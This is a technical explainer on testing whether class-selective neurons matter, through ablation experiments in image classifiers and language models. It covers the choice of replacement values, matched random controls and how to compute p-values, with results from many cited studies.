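The place data have 200 test images per class. With $f$ = 4%, the standard deviation is 1.4 points. The largest of 365 random changes is typically about three standard deviations, so removing this unit would seem to lower some class's accuracy by about 4 points. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and only 50 test images per class, the same calculation gives about 10 points.

The bed unit's 23-point drop is far too large to be chance. The other drops of over 10 points are probably real too, because under these assumptions a harmless unit could only cause one by changing the outcome for nearly a quarter of all images. But when drops are smaller or there are fewer images per class, the result for the worst-hit class can make an irrelevant unit look specialised.

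Zhou and colleagues ran a control that addresses much of this problem. They rotated the layer's activations at random, set one coordinate to zero and rotated back, which removes a random combination of units rather than a single one. Removing a random direction could damage just as many classes by chance, but removing single units still caused larger worst-class drops in both AlexNet and the more modern ResNet18.

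Another weakness, which Leavitt and Morcos point out, is that the worst-hit class isn't always the class the unit prefers. A unit could respond most to beds, and it would still get a high score if removing it lowered accuracy most on car parks. Researchers could avoid this by choosing the class before the ablation. They could find each unit's preferred class on one set of images and measure the drop for that class on another set, so that picking the largest drop doesn't inflate the result. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos recommend this sort of prediction, for example that removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are.

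Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, report a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude between selectivity and the worst-class drop. They call it significant but relatively weak, because some highly selective units were critical for a class and many others were unimportant. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, since chance variation in the worst-hit class weakens any correlation with it. Still, knowing that a unit is selective leaves much uncertainty about whether any class depends on it.

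How much a class depends on single units also varies with training. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet with dropout in the bed unit's layer, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step. Ablating a unit in that layer then caused a much smaller accuracy drop in the worst-affected class, as expected if the network had learned not to rely on any single unit. Batch normalisation also reduced these drops.

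### Training networks to be less selective

Because ablation can't show whether a network could have learned its task without selective neurons, Leavitt and Morcos changed the selectivity of whole networks during training. A network learns by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, which is a number that measures its errors. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to it:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \cdot \overline{SI}$$

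$\overline{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer, then over all layers except the output layer, which has to be class-selective. When $\alpha$ is negative, selectivity increases the loss, so training pushes it down; a positive $\alpha$ has the opposite effect. Twenty copies of each network were trained at each setting. The table gives the results for lower selectivity.

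| Network and images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | about 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | 0.5% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | about 1% lower |

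Increasing selectivity was much more harmful. Even the smallest increase tested significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, which fell to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$.

A network could avoid the penalty by spreading its selectivity across units, so that a weighted sum of them is selective but no single unit is. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the combinations of units with the highest class selectivity. As the penalty grew, these combinations also became less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum selectivity hardly changed. The network seems to have still separated the classes near its output, but no longer with single units.

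These results are strong evidence that image classifiers can do well with much less class selectivity than they normally learn. They are weaker evidence that selectivity itself was lowering ResNet18's accuracy, because the extra loss term also changes training in other ways, and many such terms improve accuracy on new images by reducing overfitting.

The experiment also doesn't show whether a particular neuron matters in an ordinary network. A network trained without the penalty may rely heavily on its bed unit even though another network could recognise bedrooms without one. Someone who wants to explain a given model needs to know what that model depends on, and ablation is still the way to test this. The training experiment is more relevant to the general claim that networks work by using selective neurons.

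### Selectivity early in training

If networks can do without most of their class selectivity, it is unclear why they learn it. To investigate, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked ResNet-50 networks as they trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). They divided each network into four successive modules. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

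At various points in training, they removed units from most to least selective and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing units in random order. In the first and third modules, and less clearly in the second, removing selective units did more damage in the early epochs than it did later. Damage from random removal stayed about the same throughout.

Still, removing random units from those modules did more damage than removing selective ones at every stage of training, including the early one. The last module was the only one where removing the selective units first did more harm. By contrast, Morcos and colleagues found no relationship between selectivity and importance in later layers, but they removed units one at a time, while Ranadive and colleagues removed them cumulatively. Removing many units together can reveal effects that redundancy hides.

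Ranadive and colleagues then suppressed selectivity in the first three modules, using the same kind of extra loss term with $\alpha = -20$. When they applied the term from the start, accuracy was clearly worse throughout training. When they first applied it at any epoch from 1 to 5, the network did almost as well as one without it. Whatever selective units contribute in these modules seems to come in the first epoch.

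This is compatible with the benefits that Leavitt and Morcos found from suppressing selectivity throughout training, because the penalties differed in strength. In ResNet-50, a penalty of −1 from the start made little difference, and the harm appeared at −5 and beyond. When Ranadive and colleagues switched the penalty off after the first few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover.

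"On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training" describes the selective units that remain in the early and middle layers of a trained network as vestigial, or left over from a stage when they were useful. It suggests that an untrained network behaves almost like a single linear layer, so later layers can use class information from early layers directly, as a crude shortcut. That explanation is speculative, but more broadly, a neuron may be selective because of what the network needed early in training, in which case ablating it after training would have little effect.

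### The sentiment neuron after ablation

OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) announced Radford and colleagues' discovery of a sentiment neuron in their text-predicting network and described it as containing "almost all of the sentiment signal".

Donnelly and Roegiest tested the claim in 2019 by training sentiment classifiers on the same network's activations, with and without the unit. The table gives the classifiers' percentage accuracy on four collections of reviews.

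| Activations available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Without the sentiment neuron, accuracy fell by at most 0.66 points, and on the Stanford collection it rose slightly. The other 4,095 units evidently contained nearly all the same information. On its own, the sentiment neuron was only 0.8 to 3.2 points less accurate than the full set of units.

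Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets 100 units against one. A more striking result came when they deleted units from the full classifier in order of weight, starting with the highest. With only the 100 or so lowest-weighted units left, the classifier was still as accurate as the sentiment neuron alone.

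So the sentiment neuron does not contain almost all of the sentiment signal, if that means that other units lack it. But calling the experiment an ablation overstates what it shows about the network. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the input of a separate classifier and then retrained that classifier, so it could find the same information in other units. They did not remove the unit from the text-predicting network and measure how well the network then predicted reviews. The unit could be important for that task even though a classifier can manage without it. Radford and colleagues steered the network's text by fixing the unit's value, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

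Later work suggests that sentiment in a transformer can involve many neurons. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a single direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream that represents sentiment, and several neurons whose outgoing weights point along it. One is active on negative words after a contraction such as "don't", and another on words like "however" when they follow something negative. The description rests on individual examples rather than an ablation of the whole group. If it is right, each of these neurons handles a special case, and no single one would be the model's sentiment neuron.

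### Results from language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments on language models give mixed support to the older results. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tested neurons selective for semantic roles, such as who performs an action (the agent) and when it happens. For each role, it set the weights of the selective neurons to zero in models of four sizes, trained the models further on a task that involves identifying the roles, and measured performance on that role.

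Removing the neurons for time lowered performance on time by 2.4% to 4.9%, depending on the model. Removing the neurons for location and manner had almost no effect. Removing the neurons for agents lowered performance by 2.9% and 1.9% in the two smaller models, but raised it by 1.9% and 14.4% in the two larger ones.

The proposed explanation is that larger models develop redundant or interfering representations, so removing some of them helps. That is possible, but each of these figures comes from a single training run, so the 14.4% gain may not be reliable. A model can also repair the damage during the further training, much as the sentiment classifiers did when retrained. A result near zero therefore doesn't show that the original model did not use its location neurons.

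Evidence from word senses suggests that selective neurons can matter to the output. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, removing the neurons selective for one sense of a word raised GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other sense. Removing the same number of neurons that don't distinguish the senses changed perplexity by −0.07 and +0.17, respectively. As with the bed unit, the damage appears on the inputs the neurons respond to and would nearly vanish in an average over all text.

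*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* chose its "task-selective" neurons by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron affects performance on a task. "Selective" here therefore describes a neuron's estimated effects, not its responses. Removing the neurons chosen for physical reasoning caused clear, specific damage. The models reached wrong conclusions but still wrote well-formed sentences, a pattern that was broadly consistent across six models. This shows that specialised neurons exist and that a gradient-based ranking can find them, but not that the neurons with the most selective activations would have been the same ones.

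Where researchers measure the effect also matters. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) removed the top-ranked neurons for an emotion from every layer and measured how strongly the model's internal activations pointed in the direction for that emotion. Removing two to four neurons per layer produced a sharp drop, and removing up to 128 added little. Because this test measured the model's internal state, it doesn't show how much the emotion in the model's text would change.

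Nor would it be easy to repeat the unit-by-unit test of Morcos and colleagues in a large language model. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* measured the effects of removing single neurons on two separate halves of the data, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.059. Such noise limits how well any score can appear to predict the effects. If the errors in the two halves are independent, even a score that matched the true effects perfectly would have a correlation of only about

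$$\sqrt{0.059} \approx 0.24$$

with the effects measured on one half. A correlation of 0.1 between selectivity and damage would then say almost nothing about whether selective neurons matter. For groups of 100 neurons, the two halves agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.781, and the ceiling rises to about 0.88. In a model like this, a researcher would have to compare groups of selective neurons with groups of unselective ones to get a meaningful answer.

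## How to ablate a neuron and measure the effect

Later layers need some value for a neuron's activation, so a researcher ablates the neuron by replacing its activation with another number. The measured effect depends on which number they choose, where they make the replacement, how many neurons they ablate at once, what they measure, and which data they use.

### What the replacement removes

Neuron $u$ adds $n_u w_{\text{out},u}$ to the residual stream. If a researcher replaces its activation with a value $a$, it adds $a\,w_{\text{out},u}$ instead. The ablation therefore removes

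$$(n_u - a)\, w_{\text{out},u}$$

The outgoing weights give the direction of the change, and the choice of $a$ sets its size and sign.

For the neuron that averages 1.8 on French text and 0.2 on other text, setting the activation to zero removes, on average, 1.8 times its outgoing vector from French text. Setting it to its mean on other text removes 1.6 times the vector, and 1.6 is also the neuron's selectivity score. Setting it to its mean over an equal mix of both (1.0) removes 0.8 times the vector. Setting it to its mean on French text produces no average change, because this removes only the differences between one French text and another. The term "mean ablation" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher specifies which texts the mean comes from. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists this reference distribution among the choices that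 papers often leave implicit.

The average squared size of the change, in units of the outgoing vector, is

$$\overline{(n_u - a)^2} = \text{Var}(n_u) + (\bar{n}_u - a)^2$$

where $\bar{n}_u$ is the neuron's mean on the test inputs. The mean makes this as small as possible, and zero adds the square of the mean. Using the neuron's activation on a random other input gives twice the variance. A smaller change doesn't always do less damage, though, because later layers are nonlinear.

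### Zero, the mean and other values

Researchers use five main kinds of replacement:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some set of inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on another input, drawn at random.
- Counterfactual ablation uses its activation on a matched input that differs only in the respect under study, such as "The key on the table" for "The keys on the table".
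- Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage.

The usual objection to zero ablation is that the neuron's activation may never be zero in normal operation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every input. It carries no information about the input, and mean ablation changes nothing. Zero ablation removes five times the neuron's outgoing vector on every input, which could break the model and make the neuron look like an important detector. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for a model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation but, for the same reason, repeated its main experiments with mean ablation.

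This objection is weaker for neurons whose activation function turns negative numbers into zero. These neurons often output zero, so zero is a normal value for them, but the mean may not be. A neuron that is always either 0 or 10 could have a mean of 5, which never occurs. Values outside the normal range can also activate parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs, and these can then affect the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these parts hidden pathways.

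Ablation probably can't avoid unnatural states altogether. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the other neurons in a layer nearly determine the value of any one of them, so almost any replacement creates a combination of values that never occurs when the model runs normally. They suggest distinguishing deletion, the loss of the information that the neuron carried, from spoofing, the harm caused by false or contradictory information in the replacement value.

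The two-neuron classifier from the previous section shows the difference. Its second neuron has an activation $a$ of 3 on class A and 2 on class B, and the score is $2a - 5$. The probability of A is $\sigma(\text{score})$, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class.

| Activation of neuron 2 | Score on A | Score on B | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
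| Intact | 1 | −1 | 100% | 0.31 |
| Set to its mean, 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% (guessing) | 0.69 |
| Set to zero | −5 | −5 | 50% | 2.51 |

Replacing the neuron's activation with its mean leaves the network unable to distinguish the classes, and the loss rises by 0.38. Zero resembles an extreme case of B, so replacing the activation with zero makes the network predict B with high confidence for every input, and this spoofing raises the loss by a further 1.81.

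Optimal ablation tries to keep spoofing to a minimum. It chooses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_a(x), M(x))\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the activation set to $a$, and $L$ measures the difference. In the example, $a^*$ is 2.5. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because the average over several values can't be lower than the result for the best of them.

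Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to choose between two names. For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, resampling nearly six times as much and mean ablation three times as much. The choice of method also changed which components seemed important. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. These components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so the ratios may be quite different for single neurons.

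Optimal ablation takes computation to fit the constants, and each new set of neurons needs new constants. Li and Janson acknowledge that the best constant may bring out a mechanism that the model did not previously use for the task, which would make the neuron look less important than it is.

### Evidence that the value matters

The mean gives the smallest average change, but it isn't always the least damaging choice. Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of feature maps from their CIFAR-10 networks and found mean ablation significantly more damaging than zero ablation, so they used zero in their other experiments. They don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that many units are inactive on most images. If a unit has an activation of 10 on 5% of images and 0 on the rest, zero ablation leaves 95% of images untouched. Mean ablation changes the activation on those images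 from 0 to 0.5, and these errors accumulate when hundreds of units are ablated.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated random neurons in four transformers, where a neuron was a value inside an attention block, just before the output weights. They also tried "peak ablation", which sets a neuron to its most common value. For resampling, they took activations from meaningless or generated text, or from random pixels for the image model ViT. The table gives percentage accuracy after they ablated half the neurons.

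| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.05 | 60.05 | 73.04 | 80.32 |
| Peak | 44.54 | 51.30 | 52.55 | 47.72 |
| Mean | 42.39 | 49.71 | 51.10 | 48.65 |
| Zero | 41.77 | 48.03 | 48.69 | 48.65 |
| Resampling (best version) | 29.90 | 27.01 | 24.83 | 39.29 |

Resampling was clearly the most damaging. Except in Mistral, the differences between peak, mean and zero ablation were no larger than expected from the variation between random sets of neurons. With 90% of neurons ablated, zero did better than peak and mean in RoBERTa. Most of these neurons have activations spread symmetrically around zero, so the three values are nearly the same. Feed-forward neurons usually have lopsided distributions, so the three methods may not agree as closely for them.

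Other comparisons don't show a clearly best method either. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zero ablation of five attention heads lowered performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6%, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) used zero ablation for its neurons because mean ablation gave more variable results. Running at least two methods seems sensible. If ablating the candidates does more damage than ablating the controls under only one method, the result may depend more on the replacement value than on the neurons.

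### Where the replacement happens

The formula for what an ablation removes applies when the replacement comes after the activation function and before the outgoing weights. Mean ablation gives a different result if it replaces the input to the activation function instead. Suppose that input is −3 on half of all texts and 1 on the other half, and the function turns negative numbers into zero. The activation is then 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5, but replacing the input with its mean of −1 would give an activation of 0.

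In a gated layer, a neuron's activation is the product of two values, and the right place to intervene is after the multiplication. Replacing only one factor with its mean lets the other vary with the input, so the neuron still carries information. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* intervened at the input to the matrix of outgoing weights, which is the correct point in both gated and ordinary layers. Code that intervenes at the wrong point usually runs without an error message, so checking that the intended values have changed is worthwhile.

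Some researchers ablate coordinates of the residual stream instead of feed-forward neurons, as Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) do in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. This is a larger intervention, because it overwrites what every layer up to that point has written to the coordinate.

Researchers also have to choose the token positions at which to ablate the neuron. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists this as one of six choices in an ablation experiment. A French neuron, for example, may fire on every French word in a prompt. If a researcher ablates it only at the last token, attention heads can still bring in its signal from earlier words, so the experiment tests only what the neuron adds just before the answer. Ablating at every position tests everything the neuron does. When the model writes a longer text, the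 neuron's activation has to be replaced at each new token as well.

The ranking also depends on the token positions used to score neurons. The modularity study scored them at the last token of the prompt, so its lists could miss neurons that matter at earlier tokens.

### One neuron, a group or a series

Removing a group subtracts the sum of its members' contributions:

$$\sum_{u} (n_u - a_u)\, w_{\text{out},u}$$

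The size of this sum depends on the directions of the outgoing vectors. If 100 neurons each cause a change of length 1 in the same direction, the total has length 100. If the directions are unrelated, the total is only about 10, the square root of 100. A group of neurons that push the model towards French could therefore have a large joint effect even if each one's effect is too small to detect.

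To see how the effect depends on group size, researchers remove the top 10 neurons, then the top 20, the top 40 and so on, and plot performance against the number removed. Morcos and colleagues plotted such curves for units removed in random order, repeated this with 10 different orders, and used the area under the curve to summarise how well a network withstands damage. When neurons are removed one at a time, the hundredth step measures the effect of removing a neuron after 99 others are gone, which can differ from the effect of removing it from an intact model.

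The modularity study varied how many neurons it ablated in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. Ablating the top 0.05% of neurons for a task lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 15.0% and on tasks in other domains by 1.2%. Ablating the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43.0% and 16.6%. The ratio of same-domain to other-domain damage fell from 12.9 to 2.6, so a researcher who tested only the larger group would have found a much less specialised set of neurons.

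### Choosing a measure

When a model answers almost every prompt correctly, accuracy can miss a large effect of an ablation, because it changes only when an answer changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a task in which a model's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong one by an average of 3.5. A margin of 3.5 makes the right name $e^{3.5} \approx 33$ times as probable as the wrong one. Suppose an ablation halves that margin on a typical prompt. The right name is then only about six times as probable, but the model still chooses it, so accuracy stays the same.

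When accuracy is near 0%, the model has few right answers that ablation could turn wrong, and its wrong answers can become much more wrong without changing the score. On two-option questions, the same problem begins around 50%, where the model is guessing.

The log-probability of the right answer and its negative, the loss, both respond to changes of this kind. Because the loss has no upper limit, a few inputs can dominate the average. If the loss rises by 10 on one input in a hundred and stays the same on the others, the average rises by 0.1, just as it would if the loss rose by 0.1 on every input. It helps to report the spread as well as the average.

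The logit difference between a right and a wrong answer is useful for measuring a specific choice, but it misses damage that lowers both logits equally. Probability and logit difference can also give different results about where an effect is. In a factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of the subject's name appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

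A neuron's effect on the margin also shouldn't be treated as its effect on accuracy. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) ranked neurons in medical language models by their effect on the margin of correct answers, and some seemed to reduce it on a set of biomedical questions. If those neurons were also lowering accuracy, removing them should have raised it. Mean ablation of the full neuron set changed accuracy by −0.4 percentage points in one model, too little to distinguish from no change, and by −3.3 in another. But the set also contained neurons with the opposite effect, and the ranking had used a different intervention, so the difference between margin and accuracy is only one possible reason for the mismatch.

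Researchers need separate scores for the target behaviour and for everything else, whatever measure they use. An overall score can hide a specific effect, as it did for the bed unit. A score for French alone can't show that the effect is specific to French, because it would fall just as much if the ablation had damaged the model's handling of every language.

### Held-out data and off-target tasks

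Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a held-out test using 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they used 500 pairs to find the 1% of units whose activation sizes differed most between the two kinds of sentence. They then set those units to zero and used the other 500 pairs to measure how often the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Across seven models, accuracy fell by an average of 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for random units. The average drops for individual models ranged from 0.76% to 20.91%.

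The split rules out chance features of the first 500 pairs as the cause of the units' effect. But an automatic procedure generated both halves, so the units could still depend on features of those sentences that have little to do with grammar in general. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* used a stricter test, which required the neurons chosen for one task to affect a different task.

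The study covered 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consisted of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different right answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each of the 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks, the researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for the first task and ran the model on a prompt from the second. During that run, they replaced those neurons' activations with activations saved from a separate forward pass (one run of the model on an input) on the other prompt in the pair.

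The contrast was sharpest for language neurons. Ablating them caused drops of 20.4% on other language tasks and under 0.5% elsewhere. The corresponding drops were 32.0% and 3.0% for formal reasoning, and 16.0% and 4.1% for physical reasoning. Social reasoning showed a similar ratio, 7.9% to 2.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Three of the eight language tasks are close variants that test agreement between a determiner and a noun, as in "that boy" and "those boys". One uses regular nouns, one uses irregular nouns, and one puts an adjective in between. Neurons from one of these tasks should matter for the other two, which raises the average for "other language tasks".

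The small effects outside language are also open to question, because the swap removes only the difference between a neuron's activations on the two versions of a prompt. A neuron that tracks whether a noun is singular or plural probably has nearly the same activation on "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", so the swap would hardly change it, even if arithmetic depended on it. Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that such swaps can't find components that the change in the prompt doesn't affect.

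Zero and mean ablation don't have this limitation, and the study repeated the test with both in Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell of the table gives the percentage drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain, followed by the drop on tasks in other domains.

| Neurons chosen for | Swapped-in activations | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
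| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The damage outside language stayed below 1% with all three methods, so the blind spot doesn't explain the result. But within language, the mean and zero each did less than half as much damage as the swap. Swapped-in activations push the model towards a particular wrong answer, while a constant mostly removes information. The ranking also favours the swap, because attribution patching estimates the effect of exactly that replacement. The evidence that these neurons are specialised is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular figure, including the 20.4%.

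## Comparing with random and bottom-ranked neurons from the same layer

Removing any 1% of a network usually does some damage. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for units in the open model Qwen2.5-3B that respond more strongly to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic. Removing the top 1% lowered accuracy on multiple-choice maths questions from 48.8% to 39.8%, but removing the same number of random units lowered it to 39.4%. The first drop is therefore not good evidence that the top-ranked units handle difficult problems.

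Ablating random neurons from the same layer tests whether removing any neurons would do as much harm as removing the top-ranked ones, and ablating the bottom-ranked neurons tests whether the ranking is informative at all.

### Drawing random neurons layer by layer

For each random set, a researcher counts the candidates in each layer and randomly picks the same number of other neurons from that layer. If there are 40 candidates in layer 3 and 10 in layer 20, every random set contains 40 non-candidates from layer 3 and 10 from layer 20. The researcher then ablates each set in the same way as the candidates, with the same held-out inputs and measure.

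A random set needs the same number of neurons from each layer as the candidate set, because ablation does more damage in some layers than in others. Suppose that removing any neuron from an early layer raises the loss by 0.10, removing any neuron from a late layer raises it by 0.01, and the effects add up. Removing eight candidates from the early layer and two from the late one then raises the loss by 0.82. If the layers are the same size, ten neurons picked at random from both would include about five from each, and removing them would raise the loss by only about 0.55. The candidates would seem about 50% more important, even though all the neurons within a layer have the same effect. Removing random sets of eight early neurons and two late ones also raises the loss by 0.82, which eliminates the apparent advantage.

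Differences in real experiments can be much larger. *Faithfulness to Refusal* removed 30% of the rows of the weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, where each row computes one output value of a feed-forward or attention layer. When the rows were picked at random from the whole model, perplexity rose from 10.6 to 762,286, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. Perplexity rose only to 459 when the rows were again random but each layer lost as many as it would if the lowest-ranked rows by importance were removed. The rows within each layer were random both times, so the difference comes from how many rows each layer lost.

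Comparing candidates with random neurons from the same layer can still mislead. The random neurons may fire much less often than the candidates, and matching by layer doesn't correct this. They may also include neurons that do the same job as the candidates but ranked slightly lower, which makes the candidates' advantage look smaller than it is. If 60 of a layer's 100 neurons are candidates, only 40 remain for comparison, so the researcher has to shorten the list of candidates.

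### How many random sets to draw

A single random set is a poor control because the effect of removing one varies widely from set to set. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the bottom 5% of a random ordering of rows gave a perplexity of 5,647, while removing the top 5% gave 101.

With many random sets, a researcher can count how often chance does as well as the ranking. Suppose there are $B$ random sets, and $r$ of them do at least as much damage as the candidates. Then

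$$p = \frac{r + 1}{B + 1}$$

If the candidates were another random draw, there would be $B + 1$ random sets, and the candidate set would be equally likely to take any place when the researcher sorts the sets by damage. Its chance of being in the top $r + 1$ places would therefore be $(r+1)/(B+1)$. The 1 added to $r$ and to $B$ counts the candidate set itself and keeps $p$ above zero.

The number of random sets therefore limits how small $p$ can be, even if the candidates do more damage than every one of them.

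| Random sets | Smallest possible $p$ |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 5 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| 19 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| 99 | 1/100 = 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,001 ≈ 0.001 |

With five random sets, no result can reach the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, however large the effect. A researcher could instead calculate how many standard deviations separate the candidates from the random average. This needs fewer sets, but converting the result into a probability requires assuming a shape for the distribution, and a bell curve is a bad assumption when two random sets can give values as different as 101 and 5,647.

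This $p$ accounts only for variation in which neurons are ablated. The test inputs are also a sample, so the effect needs an interval that shows how much it varies between inputs. A small $p$ means the candidates are unusual in some way that affects the output, which may or may not be their selectivity.

### A worked case with attention heads

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied this test to the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Heads are larger components than neurons, but the controls work the same way. Each prompt contained four unrelated words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to copy the fourth. It was right 99.5% of the time, so Huang measured the log-probability of the right word instead of accuracy.

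The first problem was in the code of an existing program that Huang was checking. An attention block in GPT-2 places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The program set a head-sized slice to zero after the mixing, which removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. The correct method sets the slice to zero before the mixing. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

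Random controls might not have exposed this mistake, because the program would have treated the random heads in the same wrong way, and some slices of the mixed output could still matter more than others. Huang's corrected program exposes it by automatically checking that only the intended values change.

Huang then used 100 prompts to choose the five heads whose removal lowered the log-probability most, and another 100 to measure their effect. If Huang had used the same prompts for both steps, removing the top five would have lowered the log-probability more than removing almost any random set, even if the differences between heads had been noise.

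| Heads | Average drop in log-probability | 5th to 95th percentile of random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.412 | |
| Random, from the whole model | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random, from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A drop of 0.412 cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. None of the 1,000 random sets from the same layers, or the 1,000 from the whole model, caused as large a drop, so $p$ was about 0.001 in both comparisons. Three of the five heads are in the first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last. The average drop was larger for the same-layer sets than for the whole-model sets, as one would expect if removing any head from these layers tends to cause a larger drop, but the difference is tiny compared with 0.412.

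These figures are averages of single-head effects. Huang never removed five heads together, and could build 1,000 random sets from the 144 effects already measured without running the model again. The effects of single neurons may not add up, so a researcher who compares groups of neurons has to run the model for every random set.

Huang also tested whether the damage was specific to copying, using addition problems as the off-target task. The drop in log-probability was 0.139 larger for copying than for addition, which implies that removing these heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27. Among the 1,000 random sets, 77 showed a difference of at least 0.139, so $p$ was 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to a single larger run, with 500 examples per task. In that run, the difference fell to 0.056 and $p$ rose to 0.274, although the damage to copying was still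 greater than in both controls, at $p$ = 0.001.

These heads clearly matter for copying in GPT-2 small, but there is little evidence that they matter more for copying than for other tasks. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, ablating the top five heads did damage copying specifically, with a difference of 0.492 compared with 0.023 for random heads ($p$ = 0.001). Addition is a weak off-target task because neither model got any sums right. A task that the models can do would better show what else the heads are for. All of these results come from zero ablation and might change with another replacement value.

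### Language-selective units in ten models

For their main experiment, AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a test from neuroscience for finding language areas in the brain, with 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve invented words. They ranked units by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences than to the invented words, using a t-statistic (the difference in means divided by its uncertainty). They then removed the top units from ten models with up to 13 billion parameters and tested the models on three language benchmarks. For comparison, they removed the same number of units at random from the rest of each model, using three random sets per model. The table gives the average score across the ten models and three benchmarks.

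| Share of units removed | Language-selective units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

In all ten models, removing the top 1% of units did more damage than removing random units. With only three random sets, $p$ can't be below 0.25 for any one model, but the agreement between models largely compensates for this. If the language-selective units were no different from random ones, removing them would do more damage than the random average about half the time, and the chance of that happening in all ten models would be about 1 in 1,000.

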